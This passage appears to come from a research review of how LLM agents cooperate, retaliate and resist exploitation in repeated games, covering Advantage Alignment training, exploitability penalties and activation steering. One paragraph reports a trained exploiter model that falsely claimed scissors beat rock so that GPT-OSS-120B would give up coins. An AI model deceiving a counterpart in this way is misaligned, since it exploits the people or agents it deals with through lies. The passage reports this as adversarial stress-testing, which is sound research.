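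Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested how such models cope with errors. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code, rather than choosing individual moves. Simulated populations began with four agents of each attitude, and the more successful attitudes spread until only one was left. Under the plainest prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 14 per cent of runs, depending on the model. When 10 per cent of moves went wrong, they took over in 14 to 31 per cent, still below the 33 per cent expected by chance. The models' cooperative strategies evidently lost some of their advantage when errors set off retaliation.

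Two other studies looked at how closely models follow the incentives. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that cooperation in repeated games barely changed with the discount factor or the number of past rounds the models could see, in contrast to the sharp thresholds in the theory. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents compete over production quantities and shares of a resource, and inferred from their choices how much weight each agent gave to the others' payoffs. This weight fell to near zero as soon as an opponent departed from the cooperative level, and in the fitted equations it recovers once the opponent returns. But one of the prompts told agents to punish exploitation in the next round, so some of this pattern may come from agents following that instruction.

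### Training that takes the other learner into account

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train language models further, affects cooperation. In their ordinary method, a model plays several games against a copy of itself, all from the same starting conditions. For each move, the method computes an advantage, which is how much better the player did in the rest of that game than in the rest of the other games, and then makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy, even those that started out fairly cooperative.

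The alternative, Advantage Alignment, comes from earlier work by Duque and colleagues on small networks. It assumes that the counterpart will favour whatever moves promise it the most, so the agent can influence the counterpart's behaviour by changing what pays. In place of its own advantage $A_t^1$, the agent uses

$$A_t^1+\beta\delta A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\delta^{t-k}A_k^1,$$

where $A_t^2$ is the counterpart's advantage from the same round and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone well for the agent and negative if it has gone badly.

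An example with invented numbers shows how this produces reciprocity without anyone specifying a switching rule or a length of punishment. Assume that β is 1, that there is no discounting, and that defecting has an advantage of 0.5 for the agent and −1.5 for the counterpart, while cooperating has advantages of −0.5 and 1.5. If the agent has recently done badly and the sum is −2, defecting scores 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 and cooperating scores −3.5, so training strengthens retaliation. If the sum is +2, defecting scores −2.5 and cooperating scores 2.5, so training strengthens cooperation.

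Piche and colleagues applied this to Qwen 2.5 7B. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies averaged 2.96 per round, compared with 1.00 without the extra term. A harder game, Trust-and-Split, requires conversation. Each round, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values coins at 10 each, and the other values them at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many of ten coins they want. The total is highest if both tell the truth and the winner takes all the coins, which gives each player 50 on average. If both always demand all the coins, they split them and average 27.5.

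| Agent in Trust-and-Split | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both players' rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained on its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

On Lerer and Peysakhovich's Safety measure, the Advantage Alignment agent scores −1.3 and the unconditional cooperator −10. The Advantage Alignment agent also gives its counterpart a reason to cooperate, since a cooperative agent earned 37.1 against it, 7.1 more than a greedy one. It is not entirely fair, however, because it earned 44.9 itself against the cooperative agent. In a sample game, it demanded more after its counterpart had been greedy and cooperated again once the counterpart did, much like tit-for-tat. Instructing an untrained model to play this way worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce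 robust cooperation in the two more complex games.

The most demanding test was to freeze the trained agent and train a new model purely to earn as much as possible against it. Averaged over eight runs, the new model failed to exploit the agent and learned to cooperate. The same procedure found a way to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model run with little reasoning. The exploiter sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B gave up coins accordingly. This success makes the trained agent's resistance more convincing, although another learner might still find a weakness that this one missed.

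Training was less reliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method also needs access to the counterpart's rewards during training, though not afterwards. In a game where players divide several kinds of items, it worked only if the agent also practised against stored earlier versions of itself. Weis and colleagues found that ordinary training can also lead to cooperation if the opponents are varied enough, but they used smaller networks, which had to infer whom they were facing.

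### Penalising exploitability directly

A designer can also make exploitability part of the training objective. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, train a model to maximise

$$u-\lambda_e e-\lambda_c c-\lambda_x x.$$

Here u is the model's payoff against a set of mostly cooperative training opponents, e is its exploitability, c measures harmful collusion, x measures harm to others, and the λ's are weights. They estimate e by playing the model against a fixed pool of exploiters. Their formal definition of e compares an exploiter's payoff with the 3 points of mutual cooperation, so e could never exceed 2. They report values up to 5, so they must have used the paper's other definition, an exploiter's average lead over the model per round.

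Two small models first imitated example games and then trained on this objective in eight-round prisoner's dilemmas. Qwen 3.5 4B began with an exploitability of 5, meaning that it kept cooperating with defectors. Imitation lowered this to 3.125, and the new objective then lowered it to 1.25. Gemma 4 E4B did not improve on its starting value, which is 0.625 in the paper's text and 0.703 in its table. It had little room to improve, since even tit-for-tat falls 5 points behind a constant defector in the first round and no further afterwards, an average of 5/8 = 0.625 per round. An agent can do better against that defector only by not cooperating at the start.

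It is unclear how much the penalty contributed. The training method compares each game with others in its group, so a penalty that is the same for the whole group has no effect. For example, two games with payoffs of 2 and 3 differ from their average by −0.5 and +0.5, and still do if both lose a point. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this and write that they compute the penalty separately for each game. But their printed algorithm computes it once per training opponent and subtracts it from every game, which would cancel it out. They also did not train a model on payoff alone for comparison. Since the training opponents included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, Qwen might have learned to retaliate without any penalty.

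Even a working penalty protects only against exploiters that resemble those in the pool. For the prisoner's dilemma, the pool contained two exploiters, one that always defects and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting. Suppose an agent ignores any defection that follows two cooperative moves and retaliates against all others. It punishes both exploiters in the pool. But it never punishes a counterpart that defects every third round, which averages (3 + 3 + 5)/3 = 3.67 while the agent averages 2. The pool also lacks counterparts that probe, extort, or run the agent's own test on themselves. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the pool's advantage, not the worst case. Training a fresh exploiter against the finished agent, as Piche and colleagues did, is a stronger check, and a designer could add each exploiter found this way to the pool.

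### Adjusting forgiveness inside the model

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, tried to change how forgiving a model is without retraining it or rewording the prompt. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer moral dilemmas in forgiving and unforgiving ways, recorded the activity in one middle-to-late layer, and averaged the difference between the two sets of activity. While the model played games, they added a multiple of this average difference to the same layer's activity.

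Steering made the model's answers sound more forgiving, according to ratings by GPT-4.1 mini, but often made its choices less forgiving. Stronger steering led to less forgiving decisions in a trust game after a betrayal, a game of costly punishment and a game of choosing partners. In the trust game, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and cautiously sent about $30 out of $100, whereas the unsteered model was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and consider what it might gain by investing.

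So this method does not yet reliably control forgiveness. A direction in the model's activity that separates forgiving from unforgiving language does not necessarily separate the corresponding policies. Steering worked better for altruism, raising the average gift in a simple sharing game from $15 to as much as $55. Sun and Zhang tested only one small model, which made single decisions after reading about past events, so their experiment did not test how steering would affect a long relationship.

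### Drawing a language model's punisher at random

None of the studies covered here drew a punisher at random for a whole game, hid the result, and measured whether this made a language model harder to exploit. Two of the studies used a random draw for other purposes.

In Zúñiga Bolívar's simulations, each agent drew one of its 25 strategies at the start of every match. This is a mixed strategy over whole programs, some of which punish. But the opponents were also fixed programs, and none learned to exploit the mixture.

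Arumugam and colleagues randomly drew a strategy for each example game that their models imitated: tit-for-tat with probability 0.33, constant defection with 0.27, grim trigger with 0.22, and otherwise a random player, generous tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation. A model that learned the exact probabilities of the next move given only the history would have learned the behavioural strategy equivalent to this mixture under Kuhn's theorem, so imitation could be a simple way to build a randomised punisher. Their models probably didn't reproduce that strategy exactly, because their sampling favoured likelier moves. A designer of forgiving punishers would also leave out the constant defectors, which make up a large share of the mixture.
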